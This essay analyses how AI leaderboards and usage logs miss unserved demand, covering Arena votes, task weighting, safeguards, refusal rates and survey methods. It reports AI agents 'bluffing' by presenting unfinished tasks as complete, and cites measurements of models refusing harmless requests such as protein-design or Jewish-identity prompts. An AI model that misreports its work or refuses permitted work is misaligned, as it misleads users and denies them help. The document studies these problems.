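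If prompts did become harder, the fall from 17–20% to 9% understates how much the models improved. To measure the improvement, Arena could calculate the rate separately for easy and hard prompts in each subject, then combine the results using the same proportions every year. Rising expectations are more difficult to correct for. A reply that pleased people in 2023 might annoy them now, and the only direct way to check is to show people old and new replies to the same prompts at the same time.

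A recent change to Arena's voting could lower the "both bad" rate even if the models' answers don't improve. Since March 2026, Arena has turned 10% of its ordinary one-model chats into battles, and since May it has counted these votes in its rankings (*Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). In these battles, Arena discards the vote if the user skips, so every vote it keeps is a choice of one model over the other. If 1,000 ordinary votes include 90 for "both bad", adding 500 votes of the new kind would lower the rate from 9% to 6%. Gostev's figures for expert software prompts end before May, but anyone who extends the series should leave out the new votes.

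### How leaderboards count a rejection

Arena's rankings have made little use of the information in "both bad" votes. Its earlier ranking code treated them as ordinary ties and split the credit between the two models. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* introduces the open-source code that replaced it and does not describe a separate rule for these votes.

Suppose model X beats model Y in 40 battles, loses 20, and ties 40. Counting each tie as half a win gives X 60 wins out of 100, or a lead of about 70 points on Arena's scale. The lead is the same whether all 40 ties were between two excellent replies or two useless ones.

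The level of the scores doesn't help either. As with a reward model's scores, adding the same constant to all of them leaves the comparisons unchanged, so LMArena set one older model's score to 1,114 and measured the rest relative to it.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* (2025), another leaderboard, discards the same information. Users choose between "left preferred", "right preferred", "both good" and "both bad", but the ranking formula accepts only a win, a loss or a tie, so it can't distinguish two good replies from two bad ones.

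Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena 140K*, a database built from Arena's votes, gives a tie a value of 0.5 but "both bad" a value of 0, the same as a loss. If all 40 ties between X and Y were "both bad" votes, X's average would be 0.4 under this rule, compared with 0.6 under the earlier one. The lower average reflects some of the dissatisfaction, but a 0 could mean either that X gave the worse reply or that both models failed.

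There is a good argument for leaving ties out of rankings. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested four rating systems on three sets of Arena battles, in which 30% to 40% of the votes were ties. Each system predicted the result of each battle from the ratings so far, then updated the ratings. Ignoring ties in the updates made the predictions more accurate in 11 of the 12 combinations of system and dataset, by 0.5% to 3% on average depending on the system, even though the systems still had to predict ties. Dropping the same number of votes at random had almost no effect.

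The likely reason is that ties depend more on the prompt than on the models. In a sample of 3,000 battles, ties were 37% more likely for the easiest prompts, and the gap between two models' ratings made little difference to how often they tied.

Tang and colleagues didn't separate "both bad" from other ties. Two bad replies to a hard question can be a sign of unserved demand, unlike two good replies to an easy one. A developer can reasonably drop both kinds of tie from a ranking, but should then report beside it how often visitors rejected both replies. For instance, a leaderboard could show that X is the best model for questions about benefits and that visitors reject both replies to a quarter of those questions.

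### What the end of a conversation can mean

Most people who use an assistant never rate its responses, so developers try to infer success from how conversations end. But an applicant who reads an explanation and closes the app may have understood it, given up, or believed it when it was wrong. In the last case, she will discover the error only when the agency rejects her claim.

Uncertain outcomes widen the bounds. In the example with the old model, suppose the developer is sure that 450 of the 700 people in the log got help and 130 didn't, while the other 120 left without showing whether they had. The logged score could then be anywhere from 64% to 81%. With the 300 people who never asked included, the demand-weighted score could be anywhere from 45% to 87%.

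Arena has tried to extract more from such conversations in its Agent Mode, where an AI agent uses tools to carry out longer tasks, such as building a website or analysing files. When Arena launched a leaderboard for agents in June 2026, it included several signs of success:

- Users can press "approve" or "disapprove" at every turn, and the last press decides whether the task succeeded.
- If users write more praise than complaints, the task counts as a success.
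- If a user corrects the agent and accepts its next attempt, the correction succeeded. If the user rejects the attempt or gives up, it failed.

These signs are more informative than silence, but they don't remove the ambiguity. A user who leaves without pressing a button or writing a comment produces neither of the first two signs. To use the third, Arena has to decide which departures count as giving up.

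Downloads are another clue to whether users are satisfied. In one week, users carried out about 160,000 tasks and downloaded more than 50,000 files. Someone who downloads the finished document is more likely to be satisfied than someone who doesn't, though people also download files to check them and then throw them away.

Users can also approve work by mistake. Arena found that agents sometimes leave part of a task undone and present the result as complete, which it calls "bluffing". A user who doesn't notice may well press "approve". Arena has since added a leaderboard that tracks bluffing.

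Arena assigns models to sessions at random, so each model gets a similar mix of users and tasks. This makes its comparisons between models much fairer than comparing the users of rival products. But the published score is a model's improvement over the average model, so it doesn't show how many people got what they needed. It could also favour a model that is better at prompting users for approval than at doing the work.

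Two of Arena's original measures also had a selection problem, which Arena corrected in autumn 2026. Its score for responding to corrections had counted only the turns after a user complained. Suppose one model makes 5 mistakes in 100 sessions and fixes 3 of them, while another makes 40 and fixes 30. The first would score 60% and the second 75%, although the second left five times as many mistakes unfixed. Arena now judges every turn it can, so a model also gets credit for needing no correction. Arena made a similar change to its score for command-line errors, so a session without errors now counts in the model's favour.

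People also find endings hard to judge. The two people who checked Hicke and Tomlinson's Copilot data agreed 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing if both labels were equally common.

Errors in judging whether silent users left satisfied also make improvements look smaller. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 80% of satisfied users and 80% of dissatisfied ones. If 60% of silent users are satisfied, its estimate will be 56%. If a better model raises true satisfaction to 80%, the estimate will be 68%, so a gain of 20 points appears as 12. A developer can learn the classifier's error rates by asking a random sample of silent users whether they got what they wanted, then use those rates to correct the estimate. Each major version needs a new sample, since people may leave a fast, confident assistant for different reasons than a slow, hesitant one.

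### The mix of tasks can change the ranking

A developer who knew the success rate on every task would still have to decide how much each task counts. A leaderboard built from a log weights tasks by how often its visitors submit them. Jung and colleagues analysed about 136,000 Arena votes from April to July 2025 and found that about 30% of the prompts concerned software development and AI. On Showdown, coding made up 12.4% of prompts. The two studies sorted prompts differently, but the gap is large enough to matter.

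Suppose model P succeeds at 90% of coding tasks and 65% of everything else, while model Q succeeds at 75% and 70%. P scores higher overall if coding makes up 30% of tasks (72.5% to 71.5%), but Q scores higher if coding makes up only 12% (70.6% to 68%).

Something similar happens in Arena's data. None of the eight Claude models in the dataset was in the overall top 20, but three were in the top five for processing and analysing data. Jung and colleagues built an interface that lets people weight each subject themselves and see how the ranking changes. One of their scenarios is a company that makes a tutoring app for teenagers and cares little about how well a model writes server code.

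With weights from a population survey, the same interface could produce a roughly demand-weighted ranking, but the ranking would still depend on the visitors who supplied the prompts. Showdown's users, for example, have a median age of 31, and 89% have a college degree.

### Test sets built outside the logs

A test set can include tasks that nobody has typed into an assistant if its designers use a source other than usage logs. OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, covers 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the US economy, and experienced professionals wrote its tasks based on their own work. The Remote Labor Index, which Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety released a month later, draws on freelance work such as 3D design, video production and game development. Clients had paid people to do most of its projects.

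In the first GDPval results, graders rated the best model's work as good as or better than a professional's in just under half of the tasks, while the best agent in the first Remote Labor Index results completed 2.5% of the projects to an acceptable standard. Both figures are over a year old and a poor guide to current models. But they came out within weeks of each other, so most of the difference must be due to the tasks and how graders judged the work.

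The sources of tasks cover different parts of the missing demand:

| Source of tasks | Missing demand it can include | Missing demand it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Logged prompts, as on Arena and Showdown | Requests that people made and no model handled well | Anything people didn't think to ask |
| Occupational tasks, as in GDPval | Office work that employees don't bring to an assistant | Unpaid work, personal problems and physical jobs |
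| Paid projects, as in the Remote Labor Index | Whole projects that seem too big to hand to an assistant | Help that people need but can't pay for |

Arena has also sorted its prompts by occupation, into groups such as law and government or medicine and healthcare. These groups cover only the tasks that visitors chose to type, although Arena says they capture the full range of real-world reasoning tasks. The expert prompts selected for its hardest test are 5.5% of the total. Arena's prompts about medicine could have little in common with a set of tasks from nurses.

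Tests built from jobs have a different bias. GDPval favoured occupations that account for a lot of wages, and tests built from paid projects include only work that somebody had the money to pay for. Both are sensible ways to study AI's effect on the economy, but as measures of what people want help with, they give a corporate lawyer's memo much more weight than a disability claim that decides whether somebody can pay the rent. WORKBank comes closer to measuring demand because it asked workers which tasks they would like to hand over, but it also covers only paid work.

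These tests also include a clear description of the task. A professional who writes a test question knows what a good answer looks like and which files the model will need, but the applicant may not know which question on the form is causing her trouble. A model could therefore do very well on expert tasks and still fail people who can't yet describe their problem.

To build a demand-weighted score, a developer could recruit volunteers from a population survey that includes non-users. The volunteers would bring their real tasks, in their own words, and say whether the assistant had solved the problem. If 40 of the 1,000 people in the survey had a benefits form to fill in, those forms would count for 40 people in the score, however rarely they appear in the log. For a claim form, the developer would also have to wait for the agency's decision, because an applicant can be pleased with an answer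 that later causes her to lose the benefit.

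## Which unserved requests should count as preferences?

A bakery can treat all its missed sales alike because it would gladly have made every one. An AI developer can't treat all missing requests alike, because it refuses some deliberately and some people choose not to make them. Other people want a service only once it is offered, or give survey answers they would change a week later. With better statistics, the developer can estimate how common these cases are, but it still has to decide which of them count as demand.

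### Requests that an assistant should refuse

Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests about biology. Of these, 980 are harmless and 20 would help someone make a weapon. The developer can choose between a broad safeguard and a narrow one.

| | Broad safeguard | Narrow safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 500 | 50 |
| Harmful requests answered | 0 | 10 |
| Unserved demand, counting every blocked request | 520 | 60 |
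| Unserved demand, leaving out harmful requests | 500 | 50 |
| Unserved demand, counting each blocked request as a tenth | 52 | 6 |

Counting every blocked request as a preference makes the ten harmful answers look like an improvement in service. Leaving out harmful requests avoids this. The economist John Harsanyi made a similar exclusion. He thought that morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, but he left out antisocial ones such as malice. If the developer uses its own safeguard to decide which requests are harmful, every blocked request is excluded and measured unserved demand is always zero. Independent reviewers would have to read a sample of the blocked requests and decide which are harmful.

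A developer who can't sort the requests could instead cap their weight, as in the last row. The cap stops one attacker who sends thousands of requests from dominating the estimate. But it also counts the 500 harmless requests as only 50, and answering a harmful request still improves the result slightly.

All three estimates favour the narrow safeguard, but none of them shows that it answered half of the harmful requests. A separate safety score does show this. The broad safeguard blocks 51% of harmless requests and answers no harmful ones, while the narrow one blocks 5% of harmless requests and answers 50% of harmful ones. The developer then has to state openly how many students it would block to prevent one weapon.

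There is also evidence that the two scores measure different things. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 models with downloadable weights, most of them small and old. A model's rate of refusing harmless prompts had almost no correlation (−0.03) with its rate of giving harmful answers. Airavata refused 41% of harmless prompts and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of harmful ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B stayed below 1% on both. A high refusal rate is therefore poor evidence of safety, though loosening a given safeguard may still make a model less safe.

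A refusal can also be right even though the request was legitimate. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but judged that misuse could be catastrophic and that waiting for a more precise safeguard would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Counting students' blocked questions as unserved demand doesn't contradict that decision, since it only measures the decision's downside.

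### How often assistants refuse harmless requests

Refusals of harmless requests are unserved demand on any view, and recent measurements of them vary widely. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models 141 prompts about protein design, in sets of three that asked for the same kind of work on different targets, such as an ordinary human protein, a protein from the tuberculosis bacterium and a bacterial toxin. Overall, the models refused 20% of the harmless versions. Kimi K2.6 refused 91.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.7 76.6% and GPT-5.5 57.9%, while several models never refused.

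Many of these refusals did not improve safety. Claude Opus 4.5 already refused every prompt in the riskiest group, so Opus 4.7 could not improve on that result by refusing 76.6% of harmless prompts, up from 32.9%. Grok 4.20 separated the groups best, refusing 3% of the harmless prompts and 82% of the riskiest. Low refusal rates can be a bad sign too. Mistral Large 3 refused almost none of the harmless prompts, but it refused only one of 75 attempts at a separate set of prompts that any safe model should reject.

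Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 gives very different figures, reporting that the model refused none of the harmless test prompts through the programming interface and 0.34% on the Claude.ai website. These prompts covered 16 sensitive subjects in seven languages, a much broader range than protein design. Anthropic also ran the test without the separate classifiers that screen requests in the released product. Weidener and colleagues tested models as customers reach them, and almost all of the Claude refusals they recorded cited safety policy, which suggests that a filter blocked the requests rather than the model judging each case. A developer has to test the whole product to know how much demand it turns away.

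A count of refusals can miss many blocked requests. When a classifier blocks a question to Fable 5, a less capable model answers it, so the log shows a reply. This is a form of recapture. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in under 5% of sessions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, from DeepLearning.AI, reports that it happened on about 8% of the tasks in one outside test, mostly science questions. In August 2026, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier and cut these switches by about 85% in its tests. If the new version still catches the dangerous requests, as Anthropic says it generally does, most of the earlier switches must have affected harmless questions.

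Partly answered requests are also hard to classify. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* (2025) describes training a model to be as helpful as safety allows instead of refusing outright. Its example is a question about the energy needed to ignite a firework, which could come from someone planning a display or someone building a bomb. A user who gets general safety advice has had part of her request met, so the log should have a category between served and refused.

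These refusals affect some people more than others. In tests by Al Hasan and Biswas, Llama-3.1-8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. A related model refused to respond to a user who wrote only that they were proud of being Jewish. Leaving every refusal out of the demand estimate would hide this disparity.

### People who choose to stay away

Research on people who don't use a technology has long separated those who won't from those who can't. Sally Wyatt and colleagues, writing about the internet in 2002, described four groups:

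- resisters, who never wanted to use it;
- rejecters, who tried it and chose to stop;
- the excluded, who never had access;
- the expelled, who lost access against their will.

Christine Satchell and Paul Dourish (2009) added more kinds of non-use, including relying on someone else to use the technology for you. If the benefits applicant's nephew asks a chatbot about her form, the log records her demand under his name.

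Zhou and colleagues build on this work to argue that developers should make non-use a choice. That goal gives developers a reason to help people who find chatbots difficult, but not to keep pressuring people who object to them.

Suppose 1,000 people have a benefits form to fill in. Of these, 600 use an assistant, 250 would like to use it but find it too difficult, and 150 object to it. Counting everyone who stayed away as missing demand gives 400 people, 60% more than the 250 who want the service. It also makes good remedies look less effective. If free lessons bring in 100 people, the developer will calculate that the lessons reached a quarter of the missing users, when they actually reached 40% of those who wanted the service. And if objectors tend to be younger or better educated than people who find chatbots difficult, a survey of all 400 will misrepresent what new users would ask for.

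Some objectors should arguably be counted anyway. They have the same forms to fill in as other people, and their objections to today's assistants may not apply to a different one. Someone who refuses to send her medical history to a company might use a program that runs entirely on her own computer. Many of the non-users in Pew's survey gave privacy as a major reason, so this group could be large. But others object to AI's effects on jobs or the environment, which better privacy would not address. Counting them as unserved would treat their decision not to use AI as a fault in the product.

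A survey can separate these groups by asking what would have to change before the person used an assistant, with "nothing would change my mind" as one of the answers. It could also ask users a similar question. If a benefits office closes its telephone line and sends everybody to a chatbot, the chatbot's log will include many people who would rather have talked to a clerk.

### Wants that adjust to what is available

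People can also stop wanting what they can't have. The philosopher Jon Elster called preferences that change this way adaptive preferences in *Sour Grapes* (1983), named after the fable of the fox who decides the grapes he can't reach are sour. If the fox didn't want the grapes anyway, keeping them from him seems to do him no harm, and Elster thought a theory of welfare that accepts this conclusion must be incomplete.

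The economist Amartya Sen cited a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine, in which nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with about one in 40 widows. Sen thought the widows reported less illness because they had learned to expect little. Martha Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh whose village had no reliable clean water. They had apparently felt no anger about this until a government programme taught them that they could expect better. They then began to demand clean water and electricity.

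If wants adjust in this way, a survey will find the least unmet demand among people who have gone without help the longest. An applicant who has struggled through every form alone may say that she manages fine, while someone who has always had an accountant may report a great need for help. Weighting the survey to match the population would not correct this, because the answers of people who have gone without help would still understate their need.

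A company can misuse this argument to dismiss anyone who doesn't want its product. Some people really are content without an assistant, and Elster distinguished wants that shrink without a person noticing from wants she deliberately gives up. He also suggested a way to tell adaptation from learning. Someone who has learned from experience that she likes something should still want it after it becomes unavailable, whereas an adapted want changes back. A developer could therefore give people a form-filling tool for two months, withdraw it, and later ask whether they still want it. The test is imperfect because people often resent losing something they wouldn't have missed if they had never had it.

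Sen and Nussbaum both concluded that satisfied preferences are not enough to judge how well people are doing, and proposed looking at what people are actually able to do and be. For benefits forms, that would mean counting the people who are entitled to a payment and don't receive it. This count doesn't depend on what people expect, but it works only where there is broad agreement on what they should be able to get. No similar count could be made for help with writing poems, because there is no such agreement on who should have it.

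### Demand that a service creates

The opposite worry is that a new service creates the want it satisfies. John Kenneth Galbraith argued in *The Affluent Society* (1958) that if producers create wants through advertising and example, satisfying those wants can't justify the production. If a million people talk to a new AI companion every night, its developer may conclude that they were all lonely before it launched. Some of them were, but others may have formed the habit because the companion was available and replied warmly.

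Friedrich Hayek replied in 1961 that nearly all wants beyond the most basic arise partly through other people's influence. Nobody would want a particular novel if its author had not written it, and that doesn't make literature worthless. His reply is convincing, though limited. The desire for the Ghibli family portraits was new too, and there was nothing wrong with enjoying them.

But Hayek's point is about whether a want is worth satisfying, while an estimate of demand before a launch depends on whether the want existed then. If a developer counts all use of a new feature as previously unserved demand, every popular launch will count as evidence of an unmet need. It would be better to report use after a launch separately from needs that people had described beforehand. For habits such as late-night companionship, the developer could also ask users after a few months whether they are glad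 they started, because the usage log counts them as demand even if they aren't.

### Answers without a settled preference

Surveys and ratings also rely on people having a preference to report. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question changed almost at random from one interview to the next. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes, because the person has no real opinion but answers to be cooperative or to avoid seeming ignorant.

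*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same problem in the human ratings used to train assistants. One annotator saw a chatbot answer "Hello" with a friendly greeting three times and rated the reply 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another rated the harmfulness of two requests for help disabling a nuclear reactor's safety systems and gave one 100 and the other 0, though they differed only in wording. Among pairs of harm ratings for prompts with the same meaning, 17% differed by more than 30 points.

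The paper's best-known result is that filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6% of cases. This is weaker evidence of missing preferences than it sounds. Annotators counted as inconsistent if their ratings varied a lot across prompts on the same theme, relative to their usual variation. Someone who carefully separates mild prompts about drugs from serious ones could therefore count as inconsistent, while someone who rates them all 90 would not. The reversals also came from simulated panels of five people. Panels drawn from the more consistent half of annotators changed the verdict on 17 prompts, compared with 11 for panels from the less consistent half.

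Ghafouri and colleagues also report that filtering shifts average ratings by 13 points. But that is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of annotators, so removing the less consistent half would move the overall average by only about half as much. The more consistent half saw more harm, so filtering makes the standard stricter as well as less noisy. The researchers leave open whether a reward model trained on the filtered ratings would be any better.

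If people give unstable ratings to a reply on their screen, their answers about a service they have never tried are likely to be even less stable. Suppose a survey asks 1,000 people whether they would let an assistant fill in their benefits form, and 400 say yes. Two weeks later, the developer asks them again, and 200 give a different answer. If everyone with a real opinion repeats it and everyone else answers at random, about half of the people without an opinion will switch, so about 400 people have no opinion. About 200 of them said yes the first time. Only the other 200 or so yeses reflect a real wish, so the survey showed about twice the real demand.

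Ghafouri and colleagues calculate that re-asking 5% of the items would add only $250 to a $5,000 rating task. Repeating questions won't catch every problem, because people can answer consistently and still mean different things. Two people may both say they want "help" with a form when one wants an explanation and the other wants never to see the form again. Offering "I don't know" as an answer also helps, since it can change a survey's results dramatically.

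An unstable answer can still be useful. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same option in 75% of situations has a weak preference, and that training on it can be reasonable. People often work out what they want only when they have to choose. The applicant may have no view about automatic form-filling when surveyed, but a firm one after using the tool for ten minutes. The later answer is then the better guide, even though using the tool helped to form it.

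### Whose wants, and with what information

Before estimating anything, a developer therefore has to decide whose wants count and what those people should know when they state them. In the group of 1,000 people with benefits forms, 400 did not use the assistant. Suppose 90 of those 400 say today that they want to use it. Suppose also that, after trying it once with their own form, 180 of the 250 who had found it too difficult want to keep using it, as do 30 of the 150 objectors.

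| Definition of missing demand | People |
|---|---|
| Non-users who say today that they want the assistant | 90 |
| Non-users who want it after trying it | 210 |
| Non-users who don't object to it | 250 |
| Everyone with a form who doesn't use it | 400 |

Each of the four figures is correct for a different question. The 90 is based on what people say now, but their answers are affected by low expectations and inexperience. The 210 is based on better information, but obtaining it requires objectors to agree to a trial, and those who agree are probably the least opposed. The 400 is closer to a measure of need than of demand, and is more useful to a public agency that wants every applicant to get help from somewhere than to a company that wants to know how many would come to it.

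The developer should write down its definition before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick whichever figure suits its plans. For benefits forms, the definition might cover adults who had to complete one in the past month, except those who say nothing would make them use an assistant. The developer would count what these adults want after one attempt with their own form, and report requests for help with fraud in a separate safety score.
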